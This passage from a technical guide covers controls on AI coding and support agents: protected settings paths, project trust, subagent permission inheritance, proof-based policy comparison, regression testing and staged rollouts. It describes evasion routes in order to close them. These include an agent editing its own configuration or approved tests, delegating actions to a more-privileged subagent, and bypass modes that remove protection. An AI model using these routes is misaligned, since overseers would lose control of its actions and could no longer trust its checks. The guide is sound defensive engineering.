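As with Codex's saved rules, a signature does not protect against someone who can replace the program that checks it, so that program needs the same file permissions as the rules.

### Protected paths

Teams often want to keep some settings inside the project so that everyone shares them. An agent program can protect these settings by applying stricter rules for writing to certain files and folders, called protected paths. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the protected paths in Claude Code, which include its own settings folder, the settings of several editors, and the scripts that run when a shell starts. They also include the saved copy of the company's central policy and its signature file.

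Claude Code checks for a protected path before it looks at the allow rules in its settings files, so a broad permission to edit files doesn't cover these. It also checks where a path really leads, in case a harmless-looking name is a link to a protected file. What happens next depends on the mode:

| Mode | What happens when the agent tries to edit a protected file |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user, who can sometimes allow further edits for the rest of the session |
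| Auto | A second model normally reviews the edit and can block it |
| Bypass | The edit goes ahead |

The bypass mode therefore removes both the prompts and the protection for the rules. Administrators can disable that mode. They can also turn on a setting that stops Claude Code's file tools from editing settings files in any mode, but preventing edits through shell commands still requires a sandbox.

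NVIDIA's security team is stricter than Anthropic or Microsoft. It holds that an agent should never modify its own configuration files, even with the user's approval, and that a person should make such changes by hand. It argues that people who see many prompts get used to approving them, and that saving an approval makes the problem worse because a later, harmful edit can go through without a new prompt.

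A small calculation supports NVIDIA. Suppose a developer wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 harmful requests succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Letting an agent edit configuration files after asking for approval is convenient, since developers want help with configuration and many of these files have little to do with safety. A company can separate those from the files that affect safety. For example, the agent could ask before it edits an editor's display settings, but have no way to edit permissions, hooks or monitoring. People change those rarely enough that doing it by hand takes little effort, and the agent can still propose the new text in its reply.

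### Trusting a project before its settings load

A downloaded project can include its own settings, written by a stranger. If the program applies permissions from those settings, this can have the same effect as the agent loosening its own rules. The program should therefore wait for a person to trust the project before it loads any setting that loosens the rules or runs code.

When Claude Code asks a developer to trust a project, it lists the project's allow rules and the extra directories the project would let it access. It also ignores a project's instruction to start in auto or bypass mode. Claude Code normally applies a developer's personal settings file without waiting for the developer to trust the project, but if the file is part of the repository, it treats the file as a project file and waits for that approval.

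When Claude Code runs unattended, nobody can answer its questions. It skips the project's allow rules in these runs, but it can still use other content from the repository, such as hooks. Anthropic advises developers to decide what may run before they start an unattended job in a repository they didn't write. The simplest precaution is to start the job without the project's settings. Turning hooks off in personal settings isn't enough, because the project's settings can turn them back on.

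VS Code has a similar feature, Workspace Trust, with a Restricted Mode for projects the user hasn't trusted yet. Microsoft recommends opening an unfamiliar project in that mode and checking its automatic tasks, hooks and tool-server commands before trusting it. After the user trusts a project, its tool servers can start without another prompt.

The weakness of this protection is that users must decide whether to trust the code, often before they have read any of it. In Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (2026), a member of the VS Code team doubted that the editor would ever open everything in Restricted Mode, saying this would confuse people and change the product too much. By July, however, GitHub (2026) had announced that users could browse a new folder safely first and trust it when ready. This order is better because people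 can look at the settings before they decide.

Claude Code records trust for a location, usually the whole repository, not for a specific version of its settings. A project that was safe when the developer trusted it can later receive a bad settings file. Shared settings files therefore need human review whenever they change, as code does.

### Agents that start other agents

Many agents hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. A subagent should have no more permissions and no less monitoring than its parent, the agent that started it.

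A subagent must be permitted to take only actions that its parent may also take. If the subagent may take an action that the parent may not, the parent can get around the rule by delegating that action. When the subagent's permissions are a subset of the parent's, delegation adds nothing to what the parent can already do. The same holds along a chain, because a subagent's own subagent is also limited to a subset of the original parent's permissions.

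The condition is reversed for monitoring, so the company should record at least the same kinds of events for the subagent as it does for the parent.

The system can enforce the first condition by calculating the subagent's permissions instead of accepting what its settings request. If *R* is the requested set, the subagent gets *P* ∩ *R*, the actions that are in both. Suppose one of the support company's agents starts a subagent to write to a customer:

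- *P* = {look up orders, correct addresses, email customers}
- *R* = {look up orders, email customers, export the customer list}
- *P* ∩ *R* = {look up orders, email customers}

The subagent can't export the customer list, because its parent can't. It can't correct addresses either, because it didn't request that permission and doesn't need it.

Some actions need approval, so a simple yes or no isn't enough. The system can then apply the stricter of the two rules to each action:

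| Action | Parent's rule | Subagent's own settings | Rule for the subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Refund $150 | Allow | Block | Block |
| Refund $400 | Hold for approval | Allow | Hold for approval |
| Export the customer list | Block | Allow | Block |

An agent and its subagents should share any limit on a total, such as daily spending. If an agent may pay out $1,000 a day and starts five subagents with the same limit, the group could pay out $6,000 a day, even though no subagent has a permission that its parent lacks. The payment system should count payments by all six agents against one limit.

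In auto mode, Claude Code comes close to this approach. It applies the parent session's rules to every action a subagent takes and ignores any permission mode set in the subagent's own file. The reviewing model checks the subagent's task before it starts and its work when it finishes. By default, it also blocks attempts to launch a separate agent that would run without human approval or a sandbox, but this last check relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong.

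An operating-system sandbox more reliably ensures that subagents on the same machine inherit their parent's limits, because it restricts every process that starts inside it. Those limits don't apply when a task moves to another machine or an outside service. The subagent's access there depends on its credentials, so the parent should give it a short-lived token that covers only the delegated task.

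A subagent from a different product may be unable to apply the parent's rules. Microsoft has a similar problem in VS Code, which can run Claude and Codex as well as Copilot. Claude and Codex can't enforce the controls that companies set centrally for Copilot, so VS Code disables both when those controls apply, unless an administrator permits them. Even when permitted, they don't follow those controls, so the administrator has to set up equivalent rules in each product.

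There is little evidence on how often delegation widens permissions. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists this problem among 193 threats and calls for explicit controls on delegation. The researchers compiled the list with the help of generative AI and didn't measure how often the threats occur. The argument for inheritance rests mainly on the logic of the sets.

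### The trade-off in central policy

A company can prevent much local tampering by setting the rules in one place. An agent on a developer's laptop can't edit a policy in the administrator's console, and anyone checking the intended rules has only one policy to read. But one bad change reaches the whole fleet, in Claude Code's case within about an hour.

Suppose a company has *n* machines. Let *q* be the chance that something on a given machine loosens its local rules in a year, and *c* the chance that a bad central change loosens the rules on every machine that year. The average number of machines with loosened rules each year is then *n* × *q* under local rules and *n* × *c* under central rules. Central policy is therefore better on average whenever *c* is smaller than *q*, regardless of the size of the fleet.

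With 300 machines, *q* = 5% and *c* = 2%, an average of 15 machines a year lose a rule when rules are local, and 6 when they are central. But the central average comes from one year in 50 in which all 300 machines lose a rule together, and 49 in which none do. The figures are invented, and they leave out how long each fault lasts. The rare large failure might be worse than the steady small ones if an attacker could exploit the same gap on every machine at once, or if the company couldn't cope with 300 incidents in a day.

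For most companies, central policy is probably still the better choice, because one policy is much easier to protect and check than 300. The company can also reduce the damage from a bad change:

- It can keep a few essential limits in a protected file on each machine, as it would to guard against a stolen Owner account, provided that the product applies the stricter rule when it combines the two sources.
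- It can apply different policies to different groups, so that one mistake doesn't affect everybody. The documentation for Claude Code is inconsistent about this. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* lists separate policies for groups as unsupported, while the company's guide to managed settings describes them as available on Enterprise plans, so administrators should check their own console.

Administrators can also keep central control of a policy that is stored on individual machines. They can write one policy and use device-management software to deliver it to a file on every machine, and the operating system can stop users from modifying that file. GitHub has added a similar option for Copilot, a managed settings file for machines outside device management. Somebody has to set that file's ownership correctly, or an agent running under the developer's account may be able to edit it.

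## Reviewing and testing a rule change before release

Even when nobody can bypass the approval process, a reviewer has to judge each proposed change. The text of an edit can be misleading, so the review should start with what the new rules would let an agent do.

### Working out the direction of a change

A single rule change can both loosen and remove permissions. It loosens them if the new rules permit any action that the old rules did not, and removes them if the new rules no longer permit an action that the old rules did.

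Suppose the support company's agents may refund up to $200 on any order without approval. A manager proposes a limit of $300, but only for orders from the last 90 days. All other refunds would go to a reviewer.

| Refund | Old rule | New rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 on last week's order | Allow | Allow | None |
| $250 on last week's order | Hold | Allow | Loosened |
| $150 on last year's order | Allow | Hold | Tightened |
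| $250 on last year's order | Hold | Hold | None |

If many customers ask about old orders, the agents might make fewer unreviewed refunds than before. The change still counts as loosening because some $250 refunds no longer need a reviewer. The test isn't based on totals, because blocking many harmless actions doesn't make up for permitting a dangerous one.

Because rules can also hold an action for approval, the company needs to make the comparison twice. In the first, *A* and *B* contain only the actions that go ahead without a person's approval. In the second, they also contain the actions that go ahead once a person approves them. If an edit replaces a ban on exporting the customer list with an approval step, only the second comparison will show a difference.

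Changes to monitoring need a separate check because turning off a log doesn't change which actions are permitted. Monitoring gets weaker if the old settings recorded any event that the new ones don't. The company should also compare how long the old and new settings keep records, what triggers an alert and who receives it.

Reviewers should also check the enforcement mode. AWS's AgentCore policy engine has two modes, ENFORCE and LOG_ONLY, and LOG_ONLY records each decision without acting on it. Switching to LOG_ONLY stops all blocking but leaves the policy text unchanged, so a reviewer who compares only the text would miss the switch.

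### Comparing two policies by proof

A real policy can cover far more combinations of users, tools and values than anyone could list in a table. Cedar, the language AgentCore's rules are written in, has no loops and keeps no memory of earlier requests, so software can translate a policy into a logical formula. A program called an SMT solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

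AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes an edit that looks stricter than it is. The old rule lets an agent apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes limited-edition products. The edit adds a condition to the exception, which now covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. If *q* is the number of units and *L* means that the order includes a limited-edition product, the two rules are:

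- Old: *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*
- New: *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200)

The comparison takes two steps:

1. The software asks the solver for a request that the new rule permits and the old one doesn't. The order must include a limited-edition product, or the old rule would have permitted it, and it must have between 50 and 200 units. AWS's example is an order for 73 units.
2. The software asks for a request that the old rule permits and the new one doesn't. The old rule permits only orders of 50 or more units without limited-edition products, and the new rule permits all of those. The solver proves that no such request exists.

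The edit therefore only loosens the policy. A tester who tried limited-edition orders of 20 and 500 units would have missed this, because both versions refuse the discount for both orders.

The answers to the two steps give the four verdicts in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced free tools for making these comparisons:

| Does the new policy permit anything new? | Does it stop permitting anything? | Verdict |
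|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

The manager's 90-day proposal would be "incomparable". The release system should treat that verdict as loosening.

The tools are also useful when an edit should not change what the rules allow. In AWS's example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing app into three shorter ones to make it easier to read. The comparison returns "less permissive" because the new version stops owners from viewing their own private photos. The developer then rewrites the rules until the comparison returns "equivalent".

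These results are only as reliable as the translation into logic. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents computer-checked proofs for five Cedar analyses, including one that tests whether one policy allows everything another allows. If the solver is correct, the analyses miss no violations and report no false ones. In trials on eight example applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, so a company could run the comparison on every proposed change.

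AWS has a similar check for IAM policies, which control access to its cloud services and therefore what an agent can do with its cloud credentials. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, the customer submits the old and new policies. PASS means the new policy allows no new access, and FAIL means it might. The check also fails a change in the rare cases it can't decide, according to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, so a reviewer may have to look into a false alarm, which is better than approving new access by mistake.

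The check is an optional step in the web console's policy editor, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. A company that wants to check every change should have its release system run the check through the API and block any change that gets a FAIL unless a second person approves it.

Comparing each version only with the last one can let through ten small increases, each approved separately, that add up to a limit nobody would have accepted in a single change. It also lets through a policy that was too broad from the start, as long as it gets no broader. PocketOS had the second problem, since its token could delete volumes from the day Crane created it.

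AWS lets customers use any policy as the reference, so a company can also compare each proposal with a version it has reviewed thoroughly. Another AWS check tests whether a policy grants particular actions. The company can list actions that no agent may take, such as deleting a storage volume, and use this check to test every new version for them.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Some rules depend on what an agent has already done, such as a limit of one payment per customer. AWS now supports these rules in AgentCore through a second language, Dogwood. Comparing the old and new versions of such a rule one request at a time can't show whether the change is safe.

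Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example of a rule change that blocks a legitimate task and permits a forbidden one. An agent is allowed to delete objects A and B once each. The software holds two single-use permissions, the first for B and the second for A, and uses the first one that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again.

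One system checks whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. Its developers tested it on 51 revisions they wrote themselves, and it certified all 21 that preserved every sequence and none of the other 30. This check protects legitimate work but does not establish that a revision is safe. For instance, raising the number of times an agent may send a report from one to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second send.

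*Tether* (2026) covers the safety side with a method that tries to prove that a policy never lets an agent reach a forbidden state, such as having secret data in its context, however many calls the agent makes. If the proof fails, the software searches for a sequence of calls that breaks the rule. Companies whose rules include quotas or running totals need both kinds of check.

### What a proof leaves out

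A proof covers the rules as written, which may not be the rules the company needed. Shivakumar and colleagues point out that a monitor can't enforce a requirement missing from its policy. They also assume that each tool does only what its description declares.

Comparing policies doesn't reveal changes to the tools they govern. Suppose a policy lets support agents use a tool called "query customer database", and a programmer changes the tool so that it can also delete records. Every comparison will still return "equivalent" because the policy is the same, but the agents can now delete customer records. A change to a tool's powers therefore needs the same review as a change to a rule. A tool that accepts any database command is too powerful to control with a simple allow rule.

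The values in a request can also be wrong. In one of AWS's sample policies, the customer's tier comes from a sign-in token that the model can't alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. If the support company's 90-day rule relied on an order date that the model supplied, a wrong date could get a refund past the reviewer, so the payment system should look up the date itself.

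Finally, the comparison covers only the policies the company submits. AWS notes that its IAM check can't establish whether an account belongs to a particular organisation, because that information is stored elsewhere. If an agent's settings come from several sources, the company should compare the effective policy before and after the change. Comparing only the edited file would miss cases like the Claude Code example, in which one new console setting displaced a whole file of deny rules.

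### Regression tests for prompts and filters

Nobody can list exactly what a model will do after reading a system prompt, so no comparable proof exists for prompts. Filters with a threshold are a partial exception. Raising the cut-off always loosens the filter, but only tests can show how much more harmful text gets through. If the company replaces the model that produces the scores, nobody knows without testing whether the filter has become looser or stricter.

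For these changes, companies use regression testing: they run the same cases on the old and new versions to see whether anything has become worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of cases that runs automatically whenever a company changes the model, the prompt template or the main documents the system draws on. The tests check for broken requirements, such as weaker refusals or more leaks of sensitive information, and don't require replies to match word for word.

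A prompt change can pass internal tests and still lower quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April 2026, that limited the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. After users complained about quality, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to that prompt.

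If the instruction had instead made the model slightly more willing to run dangerous commands, there might have been no complaints to investigate.

Results from language models also vary by chance, so the same test can pass once and fail the next time with nothing changed (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean the system has become worse, and that an overall score is too coarse to show which behaviour changed, so it compares groups of similar cases.

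Suppose the support company has 1,000 test cases, of which 50 concern refunds that need approval. If the pass rate on those 50 cases falls from 98% to 80% and nothing else changes, the overall score drops by only 0.9 percentage points. A reviewer who sees only the overall score could easily dismiss the drop as noise.

Muse and colleagues studied agents that fix software bugs, so their results don't show how well grouping works for safety tests. One failure can still justify stopping a release if the agent did something irreversible. An enforced rule should also give the same decision every time, so even one wrong decision means something is broken.

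### How many tests are enough

If each test has a chance *p* of failing, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 300 tests produce no failures, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit tenfold takes about ten times as many tests. *R-BED* (2026) gives 29 tests without a failure for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

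A 1% limit on the failure rate may still be too high. If the support company relied on a system prompt to hold its 100 large refunds a day, a 1% failure rate would let through one a day on average. For a rare but disastrous action, the required number of ordinary tests quickly becomes impractical.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that improving tests can help more than adding tests. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert trying to make an agent break a rule would succeed 90% of the time if the rule were weak and 10% if it were sound. One failed attempt would then reduce the odds that the rule is weak by a factor of nine. If ordinary prompts led the agent to break a weak rule 0.1% of the time and a sound one 0.05%, about 4,400 prompts without a violation would shift the odds as far.

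Comparing two versions takes more tests than many people expect. Suppose the old version of a filter misses 2% of harmful requests, and the company wants to know whether the new one misses 4%. Two conventional settings determine the number of tests. Significance of 5% means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting a real one. *Statistical primer* lists the corresponding constants as 1.960 and 0.842. With the formula in Gan (2025), *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, the number of tests for each version is

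*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

With only 300 tests per version, the chance of detecting the doubling is about 30%, so a company that sees "no significant difference" has learned little. If the old version misses 6 of 300 requests and the new one misses 9, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.5, which means the miss rate could have more than doubled. Gan recommends reporting this interval, and the company should decide before the test how large a rise it would accept.

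The usual settings also put more weight on avoiding false alarms than on finding real differences. For a guardrail, failing to detect that a change has weakened it is usually worse than a false alarm, so a company might choose 90% power, which requires about 1,520 tests per version.

Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, because many cases are easy or hard for both. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing reduced the required sample by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard. In the filter example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results would reduce the requirement from 1,140 cases to about 600.

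Repeating a test adds less information than writing a new one. *evalci* (2026) warns that treating repeated runs as independent understates the error. If the company runs 30 cases ten times each and the correlation between runs of the same case is 0.5, the 300 results give only about as much information as 55 independent tests. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 5% instead of 1%.

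### Why past cases can overstate safety

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble what the agent will encounter in use. Regression tests usually come from past incidents, and engineers have already adjusted the prompt or filter until it handles those incidents correctly, so a high score partly measures how well they fixed old problems.

Few past incidents also involve rules that are too loose, because people rarely complain about those rules. Old logs don't show how agents will behave with new permissions either. If agents have never been able to refund $250 without approval, the logs contain no examples of them misusing that permission.

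Filters can do much worse on unfamiliar text. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports a safety classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on test data from a different distribution. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the filter with the best results on published prompts did far worse on newly written ones.

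The support company should therefore write new test cases for each change that target the actions it newly permits. For the $300 limit, these might include several $290 refunds to the same customer, or a customer who pressures the agent to split a $500 refund in two. Someone other than the prompt's author should write these cases, and the author shouldn't see them before the test.

New test cases may still miss a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to calculate, after each test, an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. Testing can stop once the limit is low enough. The method assumes inputs come from a fixed distribution, so it offers little protection against an attacker who looks for whatever the tests left out.

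### What a reviewer should see

A reviewer can't judge a change from the edited lines alone. Suppose a support manager wants to raise the refund limit from $200 to $300 for the holiday season. The request could look like this:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Reason | Refunds between $200 and $300 wait two days for a reviewer |
| Direction | Loosening. Example: a $250 refund no longer needs approval. Monitoring stays the same |
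| Affected agents | All support agents, about 60 refunds a day |
| Test results | Policy comparison: "more permissive" for refunds, "equivalent" for everything else. The payment system still held a $350 test refund |
| Expiry date | 30 days after release, when the $200 limit returns automatically |
| Rollback plan | The on-call risk manager restores the previous version. The company can't recover refunds already paid |

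The release system should fill in the direction and the example from its comparison of the effective policies, so that neither depends on the author's description.

The approver can estimate the cost of the change from the number of actions it affects. If reviewers normally reject 5% of the 60 refunds each day and the average refund is $250, the change could cost about $750 a day, or $22,500 over 30 days. The risk manager might decide that hiring a temporary reviewer would be cheaper.

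For a change to a prompt or filter, the reviewer should see the number of independent test cases, the confidence interval, the results for each group, and the cases that passed before and now fail. If the results are inconclusive, the requester should state this in the request, and the company should treat the change as loosening the rule. Tests on live traffic can add evidence later, but the reviewer should know what remains uncertain before the change affects any customers.

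An expiry date prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent by default. Permanent changes need a review date instead. The rollback plan should specify which version to restore, who can restore it, and how long the old rules will take to reach every agent.

### Protecting the tests

The support company's planted test attempts a $250 refund on a dummy order. If the refund limit rises to $300, the test will fail and someone will have to update it. But the author may be able to delete the test in the same edit. The remaining tests would then all pass, and the reviewer might not notice that one is missing. Those tests would also pass if the author had removed the approval rule by mistake.

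The release system should run the last approved set of tests against the new rules, not the set that comes with the proposal, and show the reviewer every test that fails. Removing or changing an approved test needs separate approval from the rule change itself. The same should apply to skipping a test, lowering the pass mark, cutting the number of cases, or editing the company's reference policy or its list of forbidden actions.

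A coding agent that prepares a rule change may edit a failing test instead of the rule that caused the failure, so the approved tests, like the rules, need to be read-only for agents.

A test can also become useless without anyone deleting it. For example, if the dummy order no longer exists, every refund on it fails with or without the approval rule. To find such tests, the company can occasionally run them in a separate environment with the rule removed. The $250 refund should then go through and the test should fail. If the test still passes, it isn't testing the rule.

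## Releasing a rule change in stages

A rule change can pass every test and still cause problems in live agents, which receive requests nobody thought to test. A staged rollout limits the damage by giving the new rules to a few agents first, and to the rest only if no problems appear. Online services mostly use this method to catch crashes and slow responses. To use it for safety rules, a company has to watch different signals and often wait longer.

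### From package to reversal

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on running large services, calls the part of a service that receives a change the canary and the rest the control. Engineers compare the two and decide whether to continue. The support company could release its new $300 refund limit like this:

1. **Package.** The release system bundles the new rule with a version number, the approved tests and a copy of the previous version. Every agent logs the version it is using.
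2. **Canary.** 1% of the agents receive the package. The observation period starts when they have all loaded it.
3. **Observation.** The system compares the canary with the control over the same hours.
4. **Widening.** The new limit goes to 10% of agents, then half, then all, with another comparison at each stage.
5. **Reversal.** If a signal crosses a limit that the company set beforehand, the system restores the previous version and alerts a person.

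Google explains that if a release fails 20% of the requests it handles, giving it to 5% of traffic keeps the overall error rate at 1%. But 1% may look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to separately measure the canary, the part of the system running the new release. At the support company, if a canary on 1% of the fleet lost its approval rule, the fleet's approvals would fall from 100 a day to 99.

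Google advises against comparing the whole service before and after a change, because the service differs between a Sunday and a Monday even without one. It recommends running one canary at a time, for at least as long as one unit of work takes. If a coding agent spends six hours on a task, a one-hour canary won't include a complete task.

Google also warns that a client's first request may reach the canary and the next one the control group. A dishonest customer could get around a safety rule this way by retrying. If the company assigned each request at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of reaching a canary that had looser rules and received 1% of requests. Assigning each customer to one group for the whole rollout prevents this.

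### Snapstone and Meta's safeguards

After its two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare built a component called Snapstone to release configuration gradually. The company already had a method for releasing software gradually, which *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) calls Health Mediated Deployments. Before Snapstone, teams could apply this method to configuration, but it took each team a lot of work, and coverage was uneven.

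Snapstone bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it in steps, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses the change if there is a problem. Teams can use it for any unit of configuration, including a data file or a single on-off flag. This would help with guardrails, because a company's permission lists, prompts, filter thresholds and alert settings are often in different systems. If the company stages changes to only some of them, a bad edit to the others will still reach every agent at once.

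Cloudflare has also divided some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. Changes to Workers, which runs customers' own programs, go to free customers first and reach the most critical groups more slowly. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of Workers this way in one seven-day period, so staged releases can still be frequent.

Starting with the least critical group is harder for a safety rule because the canary needs to include the kind of work the rule governs. The support company might choose agents that handle only small orders, but those agents would never use the rule for large refunds.

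Meta can spread a configuration change across its services in seconds. In a 2026 podcast, its engineers discuss the canaries, progressive rollouts and health checks that make this speed safer. Meta argues that safeguards become more necessary as AI helps developers work faster. It also uses machine learning to reduce useless alerts and speed up bisecting. Bisecting finds a faulty change by repeatedly testing the middle of a list of suspect changes and discarding half of them, so searching 1,000 changes takes about ten tests.

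Bisecting requires a test that fails under the bad version. A crash serves as its own test, but someone has to create one to detect a missing approval rule. If the support company keeps every version of its rules, it can run the same planted refund against old versions to find the first one that failed to hold the refund for approval.

Protecting every setting can take years. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes how a team at Meta, where thousands of services use the company's configuration system, gradually extended a protective mechanism to more changes. Airbnb's *Safeguarding Dynamic Configuration Changes at Scale* describes letting a setting's owners choose how its changes spread, for example by data-centre zone or by a percentage of running programs. For guardrails, however, a company should set minimum stages that the author of a change can't shorten.

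There is little public evidence on how much canaries help. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This is one company's estimate about service incidents.

### Cloudflare's outage of February 2026

Cloudflare had another outage while it was still introducing these protections. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks so that traffic can reach those customers. When a customer wanted to remove a block of addresses, staff did part of the work by hand. Because Cloudflare considered manual steps this close to live systems risky, its resilience programme included automating them.

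*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup task that was meant to request a list of the address blocks awaiting deletion. The task sent the filter without a value, so the server returned every block. At 17:56 UTC, the task began to delete them all. An engineer stopped it at 18:46, after Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of its customers' 4,306 blocks. Services that depended on the withdrawn addresses became unreachable.

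Stopping the task didn't restore the addresses. Many customers could announce theirs again from Cloudflare's dashboard, and about 800 blocks were back by around 20:20. The remaining 300 or so had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers finished restoring those settings at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline shows 5 hours and 7 minutes from the first withdrawal to the last repair.

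Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not the case in which the task made changes on its own. The sample data in its test environment was also inadequate.

The task worked through the blocks gradually, so most customers were unaffected. At its average pace of 22 blocks a minute, deleting them all would have taken more than three hours. But the task did not pause to check its first results, and a check after the first 1%, or 43 blocks, could have stopped it in about two minutes. A slow release only gives people time to notice a fault, whereas a staged rollout stops unless the checks pass.

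The outage is weak evidence against staged rollouts, because Cloudflare had not yet finished adding staged checks to this system. But it shows that tools meant to make changes safer can also cause damage. Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker, which halts changes that happen too fast or affect too much. The support company could add one to its release system to stop the first stage from reaching more than 1% of agents or changing any rule that the approved package doesn't name. The system should also reject an empty list of target agents instead of treating it as "all agents".

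### Why ordinary health checks miss a lost rule

Spinnaker is a release tool that Netflix and Google built. Its *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends measuring latency (how long requests take), errors, and saturation (how close the system is to full capacity). If the support company's approval rule disappears, all three measures stay the same or improve, because large refunds finish in seconds instead of waiting for a reviewer, none time out in the queue, and the queue gets shorter.

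Scoring can also hide a safety failure. Spinnaker's suggested starting point for the passing score is 95. If a canary is scored by the percentage of 20 equally weighted measures it passes, it can fail the only safety measure and still score 95, which is a pass in Spinnaker. Each safety signal should therefore be able to stop the release by itself.

A small canary also gives less protection against some kinds of harm. In Google's model, the damage is proportional to the traffic that receives the change, but Google notes that the model covers availability and not incidents such as data leaks. One agent can delete a company's only copy of its data, as nearly happened at PocketOS, and a 1% canary might include the agent with access to that data. If a change loosens a rule about deletion, the first agents to receive it should have access only to data the company can do without.

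### What a small canary can detect

The support company's agents take 200,000 actions a day, of which 1 in 2,000 is a refund above $200. If *n* is the number of actions the canary takes, the chance that it meets at least one such refund is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ.

| Canary | Actions | Chance of at least one refund above $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of agents for one hour | 83 | 4% |
| 1% for one day | 2,000 | 63% |
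| 1% for three days | 6,000 | 95% |
| 10% for one hour | 833 | 34% |
| 10% for one day | 20,000 | Over 99.9% |

A one-hour canary will therefore probably finish without using the approval rule. Google says more generally that a handful of requests gives no useful signal when a service handles many kinds of request. The formula also holds only if large refunds arrive independently and at a steady rate. They may instead come in bursts, for example after a delivery company loses a van, in which case a quiet day is even weaker evidence.

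The canary can process a large refund without revealing a fault, because a refund that skips approval looks like any other successful payment. The company might watch for approval requests from the canary and stop the release if there are none. But if it expects an average of one request a day, there is a 37% chance of seeing none on a given day even when the rule works. The company would have to wait three days before a lack of requests became reasonably strong evidence of a fault.

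Planted tests give a result within seconds, without waiting for customers to request refunds that would test the rule. As soon as a canary agent has loaded the $300 limit, the release system can have it attempt two refunds on dummy orders, one for $350 that the rule should hold and one for $250 that it should now permit. Every agent in the canary should run the tests, because a rule can load on one machine but not on another.

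Google warns against generating artificial traffic on a billing system because it might charge real customers. The support company's payment system should therefore recognise dummy orders and divert them, but only after the approval rule has made its decision. If it diverts them earlier, the tests will never reach the rule.

### Safety signals

Planted tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so the company should also watch what the rules do to real requests. Google recommends choosing a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, because people stop trusting a system that raises too many false alarms. These would be a reasonable start:

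| Signal | What the company measures | When the rollout stops |
|---|---|---|
| Planted-test results | Decisions on dummy requests, at loading and every hour | Any wrong decision |
| Approval rate | Actions held for a person, per 1,000 actions | The rate differs from the forecast by more than chance explains |
| Block rate | Actions refused, per 1,000 actions | An unexpected rise or fall |
| Alert delivery | Whether the alert from a planted test reaches the person on duty | Nobody confirms it within five minutes |
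| Rule version | The version each agent reports | An agent reports the wrong version |

The company needs to forecast approvals because a loosening change is supposed to reduce them. About 60 of the 100 large refunds a day are between $200 and $300, so the new limit should leave 40 approvals a day across the fleet. A 1% canary would produce 0.4 approvals a day, and the company would need more than a week to distinguish that rate from zero. A 10% stage would produce four a day, which the company could distinguish from zero in about 18 hours. The approval rate is therefore more useful in the later stages, and the company has to rely mainly on planted tests in the first.

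A person also needs to explain any fall in the block rate, because fewer blocks may mean that agents have stopped attempting forbidden actions or that the rule has stopped catching them. Sending a test request that the rule should block can help distinguish the two.

### Shadow evaluation

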